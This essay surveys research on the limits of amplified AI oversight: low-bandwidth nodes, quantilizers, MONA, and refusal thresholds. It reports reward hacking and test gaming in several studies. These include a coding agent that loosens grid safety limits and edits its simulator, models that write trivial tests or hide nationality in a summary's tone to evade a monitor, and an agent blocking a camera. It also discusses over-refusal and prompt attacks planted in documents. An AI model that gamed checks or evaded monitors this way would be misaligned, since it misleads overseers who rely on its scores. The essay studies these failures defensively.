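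For images, Christiano had a more concrete argument that tiny pieces could be enough. Geoffrey Irving was working on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Inspired by him, Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two players try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One player might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears. If challenged, the player supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought an honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify images by running the same steps in reverse.

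OpenAI built a version of the game with simple images, where the judge saw only a few pixels that the two debaters chose to reveal. The judge did much better than with pixels picked at random, but random pixels are easy to beat. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a fairer design, in which the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and the comparison includes consultancy, where a single advocate argues unopposed. The judges also train on the cells that the advocates choose to show, so they can learn how far to trust the advocates.

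In both versions, the judge has learned what the visible pixels usually mean. Someone who had played the game with people remarked that the players communicated mainly by drawing boxes on the picture, which helps only a judge who already knows what pictures look like. Another objection was that the method works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart in photographs, but few can list the features that distinguish them, so neither player could break a claim about who is pictured into smaller ones. The game makes it plausible that a low-bandwidth overseer could recognise cats, but it provides little evidence about faces or translation.

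Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred filtering out dangerous inputs to shrinking all of them. Commenters on Saunders's essay suggested a compromise in which a tree of ordinary nodes, each able to read a lot, designs the basic questions for a low-bandwidth tree. The first tree would have to be small enough to finish before an attack turned up. One commenter supposed that a tree of 10²⁰ nodes might be almost certain to fail, while one of 10¹⁵ nodes could succeed and still be large enough for the job. Another objected that a corrupted tree could hide an attack in its design that would corrupt the people checking it.

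### People who each saw one step

The best test of this loss in people was a small experiment with film reviews. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, chose 51 reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. For each one, someone who had read the whole review wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The same person then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second reader chose quotations to rebut the argument. Other participants each saw only a single step of an argument and judged how likely a claim was to be true. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

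Without an argument, the participants did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with subclaims, which averaged about four steps, the best settings accepted 1 of the 25 false claims and 10 of the 24 true ones, so rejecting nearly all the false claims meant also rejecting 14 true ones. A more lenient setting accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Whether the strict setting is worth it depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, and an economic model of input limits can make this trade-off explicit.

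These figures are fragile because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the data, and small changes in the settings affected performance a lot. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step. The strict rule of rejecting a claim for a single weak step also caused some of the rejections. No group of participants judged the claims after reading the whole reviews, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from seeing only fragments and how much from the rule.

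The judges' mistakes are better evidence of what is lost when they see only fragments. In eight of the nine false acceptances under the lenient setting, the judges overlooked that some key evidence was missing. In one case, the claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers. The review made clear that they were immature adults, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the clues were spread across the review and no short quotation could correct the impression. Six of the 12 false rejections involved evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without ever using the word.

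The participants also erred mostly in one direction, with average estimates above 50 percent for most steps, even when the claim was false. Christiano saw no particular reason to expect this kind of systematic error. The participants, however, had little training and no way to ask for more of the text. Even if it could ask, the node that reads a single quotation about the kids can't be relied on to do so, because it has no sign that anything is missing.

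Each quotation could run to about 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. That alone is near the upper limit in Saunders's figures, and the participants saw several quotations and a claim at once, so a true low-bandwidth node would see far less. Ought's researchers thought larger trees would help because they leave room for nuances that don't fit into two levels, but their results did not show whether two levels were any better than one.

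In an earlier experiment, from September to November 2018, people wrote programs in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled sometimes opening ten pages of notes and needing the whole ten minutes to read them. People made the most progress when a predecessor had left a step that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers could not tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software, so the relay is weak evidence about whether splitting works in general. It also limited each person's time rather than how much text they could see, and participants spent most of that time recovering context.

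### When a smaller piece helps

Reading less can also prevent mistakes in language models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared several ways of getting a model to reason before it answers. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes out its steps in one go. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, again in one go. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the rest of the problem, and then combines the answers.

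Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how faithful the reasoning was, meaning how far the written steps determined the answer. Factored decomposition was much more faithful than chain of thought but kept only some of chain of thought's accuracy gain. A model call that can't see the main question can't tailor its answer to a conclusion it has already reached. This helps an overseer who has to check the reasoning, but the lost accuracy means more benign failures. The models are three years old, and the tradeoff may be different for newer ones.

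MAKER's perfect run on the Towers of Hanoi shows how well small inputs can work when the task suits them. Twenty disks have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal positions, and only a few moves could have led to each. Apart from the fixed instructions, each call's input was therefore one of about 10¹⁰ possibilities, much closer to the number Christiano considered safe than to the one he considered unsafe. Each call had all the information it needed, because the next move depended only on the current position and the previous move.

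In 2025, researchers at MIT proposed recursive language models, which resemble meta-execution in one respect: the document stays outside the model's input, and the model writes short programs that search it and pass excerpts to further calls. In their tests, this gave better answers on long documents than the same models gave when they read everything at once. Models tend to lose track of details in very long inputs, and a call that reads one relevant excerpt avoids this. The advantage should shrink as models get better at reading long texts.

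Smaller pieces reduce benign failures when someone can tell in advance what each step needs and the rest of the material would only get in the way, as when adding up the maintenance bills for two tram designs. Smaller pieces increase benign failures when nobody can tell which parts matter without seeing the whole, as with the irony in a film review or what residents mean by a "convenient" route. Voting does little about these mistakes, since every copy that gets the same fragment lacks the same context.

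The excerpts that help with long documents are much too large to keep out attacks. At Saunders's rate for typical English, a 380-word excerpt could be any of about 10³⁰⁰ texts, and a planted instruction or a persuasive argument fits easily into one. Reading in excerpts can therefore reduce a system's honest errors while leaving it as open to attack as before. Limiting each excerpt to ten words might keep attacks out, but the gains that recursive language models show on longer excerpts are not evidence that the system would still understand what it was reading.

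## What is lost when nodes may not search hard for the best answer?

Small inputs can protect each node from attacks, but they don't determine what the nodes do together. Christiano warned that a group of corrigible copies may not be corrigible as a whole. Both of the ways he described that this could happen come from optimization power that no single node intends to use. The proposed remedies each give up some good answers, by ruling out certain questions, accepting a good answer instead of the best one, or rewarding only the steps that the overseer understands.

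### How cooperative nodes form an uncooperative group

The first way is memetic selection, in which some patterns of wording, argument or habit get copied from node to node more than others. Suppose one copy in the transit tree begins its risk reports with "No serious problems found", and the nodes above it, which have little time, tend to accept such reports without asking more. Distillation then teaches X to write this way, because these reports shaped the final answers. The tree now favours reports that hide risks, even though no copy wants to hide them. Christiano feared that such a pattern could eventually become a competent agent with aims the group doesn't share. He thought this could probably be solved by applying votes and input limits to whole groups as well as to single nodes, but he found the problem confusing and had no good tools for analysing it.

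The second way is to split the task into reasonable questions, such as "What does the user want?" followed by "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The nodes then run the kind of search that removed the night buses. Voting doesn't help, because every copy answers the question as posed. This is a case of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole. Christiano concluded that the person at the top has to know which kinds of optimization cause the trouble and avoid them, and that being sensible isn't enough. He could imagine an unusually paranoid person managing this today, but his hopes rested on progress in theory.

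The simplest precaution is to forbid nodes from asking for the timetable that scores best. H could still ask what residents value and ask a copy to compare two timetables drawn up by planners. But if the planners' timetables are all mediocre, the city gets a mediocre timetable.

The rule is also hard to enforce. Asking a node to improve a timetable slightly is harmless, but a thousand such requests in a row amount to the forbidden search. Detecting the search requires looking at many requests together, and the limit on inputs prevents every node in a low-bandwidth overseer from doing that. A stricter rule that also bans small improvements would prevent this, but it would ban much of ordinary planning too.

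### Choosing at random among good answers

A tree can instead let nodes search but limit how strongly they select. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). The usual model of an ideal agent is a maximizer, which picks whatever scores highest. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

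A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which describes the answers some ordinary process would give, such as a careful human planner. It ranks these answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how likely the ordinary process was to give it. With q at 1 percent, the result is as good as the planner's best work out of a hundred attempts. For any set S of answers,

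Q(S) ≤ γ(S) / q

where γ(S) is the chance that the ordinary process gives an answer in S and Q(S) is the chance that the quantilizer does. The answers that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q to begin with, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to one. No answer can gain more than that, however well it scores. The bound holds even if nobody knows which answers are catastrophic or why the score favours them.

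Suppose one in a million of the planner's answers would be catastrophic. A node that samples from the top-scoring 1 percent then gives a catastrophic answer at most one time in 10,000, and reaches that rate only if all the catastrophic answers are in the top 1 percent. A maximizer would choose a catastrophic answer every time if one had the highest score. Across 1,000 independent nodes that sample this way, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is at most about 9.5 percent. If the nodes are not independent, it is at most 10 percent.

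If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the price of this safety is easy to calculate:

| Answers the node samples from | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest chance of catastrophe per node | Highest chance across 1,000 independent nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
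| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

If answer quality is normally distributed, sampling from the top 10 percent of answers instead of the top 1 percent cuts the worst-case risk tenfold and lowers average quality by about 0.9 standard deviations. The loss is fairly small because searching harder brings diminishing returns. It would be much larger for problems where a few answers are vastly better than the rest. If quality follows a power law with an exponent of 2, each tenfold widening of the pool divides average quality by about 3.2. Bus timetables are probably closer to the first case, and new drugs or mathematical proofs may be closer to the second.

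Large trees and repeated training both weaken the guarantee. In the full ten-level transit tree, even sampling from the top 10 percent allows a better-than-even chance of at least one catastrophe. If X learns to reproduce the selected answers and then supplies the base distribution for the next round, the factors from each round multiply. Three rounds of sampling from the top 1 percent raise the limit on the chance of catastrophe from one in a million to one in 10,000, then to one in 100, and then to 100 percent, which is no limit at all. Keeping the original human distribution as the base in every round would prevent this, but later rounds would then add no ability beyond what the score can pick out of human answers.

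The base rate is also hard to check. To be 95 percent confident that catastrophes are rarer than one in a million, someone would have to examine about three million ordinary answers without finding a catastrophe. This would take one person 15 years at 200,000 answers a year, the rate Christiano assumed for writing questions, and they would have to recognise every catastrophe they saw.

A simple way for a node to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 100 ordinary answers and keep the best. This obeys the same bound as sampling from the top 1 percent, and under the normal assumption the kept answer averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. However, it takes 100 calls at every node. A model that gave such answers in one pass would need much less compute, but a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought described training a quantilizer as an open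 problem.

Some critics think the whole approach misses the point, because a system that pursues only a moderate amount of something may still have reason to stop people from switching it off. The bound partly answers this objection, since a quantilizer will rarely propose disabling its supervisors if the planners behind its base distribution almost never do. The answer fails when the base distribution comes from a model that already makes such proposals.

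### Competence as the source of catastrophe

Taylor's bound limits how often hard search can produce a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that hard search would produce one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that it usually would if the agent is capable enough and its objective is fixed. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In the paper's setup, a designer conveys limited information about their true preferences, and an agent that understands its environment maximizes the resulting approximation.

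Marklund and colleagues compare a robot controlled by an untrained neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective. The first will fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. The second would rearrange the world into something people might not recognise. They count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and only an extraordinarily competent system can cause a catastrophe.

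In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

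Their main theorem says how much the designer must convey to avoid this:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about on purpose, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by maximizing a random objective. Marklund and colleagues read D as roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, and 1/p as roughly the number of fallback outcomes the designer must list, because the first choice may be unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes of information per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

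That estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 on their scale and a random objective yields about 0.001, D is only about 4 bits. Even with p at one in a billion, the designer would need to convey at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about one's preferences, but far less than terabytes multiplied by billions. The larger figure holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that specifying any one of them takes terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows outcomes in known groups to share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could remain huge. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

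Their remedy is similar to a quantilizer. The agent maximizes

λ × (expected score) − (distance from an uninformed starting policy)

where λ is the optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designer conveys, some objective and some value of λ beat the starting point, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. They name this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees an improvement but not a large one, and it doesn't tell anyone how to find the right λ. They also acknowledge that limiting capability limits the value the system can produce.

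The result applies to an objective that stays fixed once the designer specifies it. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying agents that keep asking the designer what they want, which is closer to a tree with H at the top. They also leave open what happens when a model stops training and no longer explicitly maximizes anything. Their claim that incompetence is safe assumes that a useless system leaves things as they are, which isn't true if people rely on it to decide whether a dam will hold. The argument is a reason to keep nodes from searching hard for a fixed target, but honest errors can still do harm.

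### Good actions whose reasons nobody can follow

Another precaution lets the model search but gives high scores only to steps whose benefits the overseer can see in advance. Christiano illustrated the difficulty with an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics no human can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large class of things the AI could do for them.

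Amplification may not solve this, even though a stronger overseer can follow harder arguments. Suppose an action reliably turns out well, but it is very hard to discover why. By the time the overseer can understand that action, the model will probably know of better ones that work for even more complicated reasons, so the overseer might never understand the model's best options.

Approving whatever has worked is also risky, because an AI may only appear to have succeeded. Christiano imagined an AI that defends a computer and gets a high reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI can block the attackers, or it can disable the tools that would have revealed them. An overseer who looks only at the results can't tell which it did, and an overseer who watches the AI send a stream of bits may not understand what the bits do.

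In an online discussion with Christiano, a participant suggested giving low scores to unexplained actions and asking the model for its reasons. Christiano thought this wouldn't be enough, because the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the model proposing it may not give that reason. He saw debate between two models, if it works, as an extension of the idea. A model may also have learned something from subtle patterns across its training data, and no short explanation can convey all of them.

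People often act on experience without an explanation. A planner may know that roundabouts tend to reduce accidents in small towns without knowing why they would work in this one. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, and that an overseer who never uses it would not be competitive. But an overseer who uses it can approve the kinds of actions that only looked good in the past, so the danger can return even if the overseer never looks at the outcome of the action being judged.

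He also didn't think the tree could avoid searching. That would mean training X only to imitate the overseer's answers, and he didn't see how this could be competitive unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He was much less worried about a slow overseer. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation as the model, training can consult it less than a tenth as often, and even a tenfold slowdown might matter less than giving up reinforcement learning.

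### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turned this kind of restriction into a training method and measured some of its drawbacks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The paper's senior author was Rohin Shah, who raised the objection about mistakes that most copies share. The method targets reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if at least two of its steps are needed for the high score.

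In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to take the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

so it learns to set things up now in order to score later, whether or not anyone understands the plan. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment by the overseer:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward for the step, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the chances of success on the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only one approved step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the model has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, for example by making a bad action look promising.

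MONA was tested on three tasks, each of which allowed a multi-step hack. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and each attempt had two steps. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary training also passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but much better on tests that the researchers held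 back. The results held across ten runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had nothing left to learn, and they thought this might have affected the training in subtle ways.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that, while the ordinary model scored well above it and received almost no penalties. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English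 than when the applicant was Welsh, and to use that tone to decide in the second step. Swapping only the nationalities sharply lowered its score but not MONA's.

The third task was Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The model should push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the attempt. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The model learned the intended behaviour when it optimized one step at a time with accurate approval, and learned to block the camera when it optimized far enough ahead. In another version, training with MONA started from a model that always cheated, and removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

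### What MONA gave up

MONA never beat ordinary training on the score used in training, but how much was lost depended on whether that score was accurate. In the programming task, ordinary training's higher score did not reflect better work, and the MONA model was more useful. In the loan task, MONA did lose predictive accuracy, getting 30 percent of the decisions wrong according to the labels in the data. Farquhar and colleagues prefer that outcome because using nationality would be unfair. But the method would have imposed the same limit if the unspoken information had been legitimate, such as an engineer's sense that a junction will jam.

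The MONA paper's own example of a real loss is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained with MONA to learn. Christiano's dilemma therefore arises even in Go, where the rules determine exactly who won.

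The size of the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true future value of each step under the best possible strategy, MONA learns the best strategy. If the approval equals future value under an expert's strategy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In an amplification tree, a more capable overseer should therefore reduce the loss, as long as its judgments are sound.

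Limiting how many steps ahead a node may optimize can reduce its ability, as Camera Dropbox shows. Adding random noise to the approval there meant the model had to optimize over more steps to do well, which brought it closer to the range where it cheats. Even with a lot of noise, there was still an intermediate range of steps where it did the task properly. With no approval at all, it also had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a real hack takes, so developers would have to set a low limit and accept the loss of ability.

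MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that checks for each test's input and returns the expected answer. Developers must therefore keep each step small enough to judge, which could severely limit a very capable system. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised improving monitoring first, but warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. They thought the fraction and base distribution for a quantilizer would be hard to choose. MONA does not require those choices, but developers must decide how the overseer forms its approval.

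### How approval lets the outcome back in

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Approval that depends more on actual outcomes should give higher scores but also leave more room for hacks.

| How the overseer judges a step | What the model can learn |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only plans the overseer could carry out |
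| Predicts how useful the step is if the model continues | Plans the overseer can follow but perhaps not carry out |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans the predictor can follow, including hacks it foresees but doesn't report |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator or in reality | Also hacks that the model can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Has the model finish the task in a simulator | Most hacks, except those that depend on something missing from the simulator |
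| Has the model finish the task in reality and scores the result | Everything that ordinary training would teach |

The main experiments used the second method. In a further experiment on loans, a fixed copy of the language model made the final decision, and the researchers used its score as the approval for the summary. The hack came back, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to decide by nationality, although that copy had never trained on the task. This is close to Christiano's worry about groups, because one copy writes a summary with no forbidden words, another makes an ordinary decision from it, and together they discriminate by nationality.

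The third method matters most for amplification, because an amplified overseer predicts better than the person it stands in for. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and predict a high score without mentioning that the score would come from cheating. Nodes in a tree could do the same if H asked them only how well a step would turn out. H would also have to ask why, which brings back the problem of reasons that nobody can follow.

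In the original Camera Dropbox experiment, the approval was calculated using the intended behaviour, which was known in advance. MONA with this perfect approval did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time, while ordinary training did so 7.7 percent of the time and cheated 91.5 percent of the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed these results from the published data without repeating the full training, and also tried an approval signal closer to a real overseer's. He trained two simple classifiers on examples, one to predict whether a step led to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it led to cheating, and used the difference as the approval. His best run had no observed cheating, but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

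The gap between 99.9 and 11.9 percent may come from too little training rather than imperfect approval. Heath's best run used 1,536 steps and none used more than 3,072, compared with about a million in the original. Most of his figures also come from single runs. If imperfect approval did cause the gap, almost all of the system's ability would depend on having a near-perfect overseer. The absence of cheating is just as hard to interpret, because blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes more skill than pushing in one box, and a model that usually fails at the easier task has little chance to cheat.

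## What is lost when nodes refuse unfamiliar questions?

A node that declines to answer can't give a wrong or malicious answer, so abstention looks like the simplest of the three precautions. The 2018 trial used it in a small way, by letting H return a question mark when the subanswers didn't fit together. Christiano's plan for tiny inputs goes much further and in effect replaces H with what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions, about ten times as many as Christiano felt safe relying on.

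He did not know whether a group of these overseers would remain universal, meaning that adding copies could make it arbitrarily smart, or would get stuck. The outcome depends on what a node does with questions that are not on the list.

### Refusing, asking and splitting

Suppose a node in the transit tree gets a question about cable cars, which its training hasn't prepared it for. It can refuse, pass the question to a person, or split it into familiar questions.

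Even a low refusal rate at each node can stop most trees from finishing. If the final answer depends on 50 nodes and each refuses 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 0.98⁵⁰ of trees, or about 36 percent, finish without a refusal. At the same refusal rate, a tree with three subquestions at every node fails to finish 8 percent of the time with one level of splitting, 23 percent with two, 55 percent with three and 91 percent with four. A ten-level tree would finish nine times out of ten only if each node refused no more than about one question in 840,000. Distillation doesn't help, because X learns to refuse whenever the tree it copies refuses, and the next tree consists of copies of X. Asking another copy rarely helps either, because a question that is unfamiliar to one copy is usually unfamiliar to all of them.

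The nodes could also carry on without the missing answers. If every node can manage with two of its three subanswers, the refusal rate settles at about 2.1 percent however deep the tree is. But about 6 percent of the splits then have a gap, so in the ten-level tree more than 1,700 nodes combine two answers instead of three. If the missing piece is a maintenance bill, the node above can probably guess it. If it is the report on risks, H may approve a design because nobody found anything wrong with it, and the refusal then leads to an honest error. Tolerating gaps also helps a malign copy, which can decline to write a risk report instead of writing a misleading one.

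Passing the question to a person preserves more of the tree's ability, and the person's answer can join the training data, making the question familiar next time. But it takes the person's time. If 2 percent of the 88,573 nodes did this, one transit question would produce about 1,770 questions for people. At 30 seconds each, the pace Christiano assumed for writing questions, that is about 15 hours of work, and unusual questions probably take longer. It is also a security risk, because the inputs that reach the person are the ones nobody has checked. If one contains an attack, the node has passed it to someone whose judgment the whole tree relies on.

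Christiano's plan was to keep splitting unfamiliar questions. Whether this works depends on how familiar the pieces are. Suppose an unfamiliar question splits into three parts, each unfamiliar with probability q. On average, it produces 3q new unfamiliar questions, so the process dies out if q is below one third. If q is one quarter, an unfamiliar question leads to an average of four in all, counting itself. If q is two fifths, there is about a 44 percent chance that the splitting never ends. The budget in meta-execution would stop it, but running out of budget is still a refusal, and it uses much more computation than refusing at the start.

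Splitting a question can also lose whatever made it unfamiliar. Suppose a tree splits the cost of a cable car into the costs of towers, cable, motors and wages, and there are good figures for each. No node refuses or has reason to be unsure, but the total is too low because it omits the cost of rescuing passengers from a cabin stopped over a river.

### When to answer

How sure should a node be before it answers? Chow (1957) treated this as a question of costs when designing machines to read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule that now carries his name comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains it, a system keeps its expected cost as low as possible by abstaining whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of refusing. If right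 answers cost nothing, a node should therefore answer only if

chance of error < cost of refusing / cost of an error

If a wrong estimate does ten times as much harm as a missing one, refusing does less expected harm than answering when the chance of error is above 10 percent. If a wrong estimate does 1,000 times as much harm, as it might when the question is whether a dam will hold, that threshold is 0.1 percent.

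Strict thresholds make nodes refuse many questions they could have answered well, which is called over-refusal. A node with a 0.1 percent threshold would have answered 999 in 1,000 of its borderline questions correctly. Chow's rule accepts a great deal of over-refusal when errors are harmful enough. Chow's 1970 paper shows that the error rate can be worked out from how refusals change with the threshold. For example, if lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 percent makes a node refuse one more question in every 100, it prevents only about one error in every 1,000 questions.

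The rule applies to a single decision, but a tree involves many. Suppose 50 nodes each have a 5 percent chance of error and a threshold of 10 percent. Every node answers, and if the tree needs all of them to be right, it goes wrong 92 percent of the time. To keep the whole tree under 10 percent, the average chance of error per node would have to be about 0.2 percent. The rule can also be too cautious, since one node with a 15 percent chance of error on a minor detail could stop a tree that was otherwise nearly certain to be right. It would be better for each node to send up its answer with its chance of error and leave the decision to H, who knows what the answer is for. Even a low-bandwidth overseer could read one extra number.

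Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals only when the estimated chances of error are right. When they are wrong, separate thresholds for different kinds of answer can do better than a single one. Agreement among copies is an easy way to estimate confidence, but in Ding's analysis, the science answers that copies mostly agreed on were wrong far too often to meet a 10 percent threshold. A malign copy's report of its own confidence is worthless.

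### Familiar attacks and harmless novelties

Refusing unfamiliar questions protects a tree only to the extent that dangerous questions are unfamiliar. Christiano's list of a billion questions mostly avoids this problem, because a question is either on the list or not, and people can search the list for attacks in advance. A tree that reads real brochures needs a looser test, such as whether a new input resembles earlier ones. That test can accept a brochure with one planted instruction because it closely resembles other brochures, and refuse a harmless question about cable cars because no one has asked the tree about them before.

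Suppose one question in 100,000 contains an attack, and the test flags 2 percent of all questions as unfamiliar and catches nine attacks in ten. The tree then refuses about 2,200 questions for every attack it stops. The same calculation applies to safety classifiers. An attacker who knows how the test works can evade it more than one time in ten by copying the style of ordinary inputs. A contractor could also exploit the refusals by spreading oddly written documents about a rival's design, so that the nodes decline to assess it.

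A node may also not know the answer to a familiar question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model will have seen countless birthdays in its training text, so a test for unfamiliar wording would not flag questions like this. But a model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen that particular one, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned only to predict such text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

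Some harmless questions cause mistakes because they are unusual. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Refusing to answer prevents an honest error, but splitting the question into "How much does each weigh?" would also prevent it and produce an answer.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Most learning algorithms try every action and see what works, which is a bad method when some mistakes are permanent. An untried action could turn out very well or disastrously, and an agent can't tell which without help. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that can ask a person what to do, and proved limits on how often things go wrong and how often the agent asks.

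Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It starts with a large set of models of the demonstrator and tracks how well each fits the demonstrator's choices so far. At each step it takes the few most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose the demonstrator is a planner, and one model gives a 70 percent chance that the planner chooses trams and 30 percent buses, while another gives 40 and 60. The agent chooses trams 40 percent of the time and buses 30 percent, and asks the planner the other 30 percent. As the models come to agree, it asks less.

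This was tested in a simulation of a travel agency whose employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The agent had about half a million models of the employee's taste, and a client would quit once the recommendations clearly didn't match their wishes. Over 32,768 steps, the agent asked the employee about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needs a restaurant in only three of every eight steps, so the agent asked in about 4 percent of the steps where it had something to decide.

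Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely. They also prove that an event which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the agent in charge. This holds even if nobody has listed the dangerous events in advance, which makes it attractive for a tree, where nobody can list all the ways a node might go wrong. The limit is weak, though, because making an event a million times rarer under the demonstrator lowers the limit for the agent by a factor of far less than a million.

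The limit on the number of questions is even looser. In the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, the theorem guarantees only that the cubes of the agent's chances of asking, summed over all time, total at most about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That sum could never exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem doesn't explain why the agent asked so rarely.

The guarantees also rest on three assumptions. First, one of the agent's models has to match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. Second, someone has to choose how many models the agent takes seriously, and a good choice depends on the true model's prior probability, which nobody knows. Third, the world has to respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the demonstrator chose it, which fails if, for example, a contractor quotes higher prices to a machine than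 to a person.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies catastrophes directly. At each step, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, so small risks add up over a long run. The goal is to survive nearly as well as the mentor would while asking less and less often.

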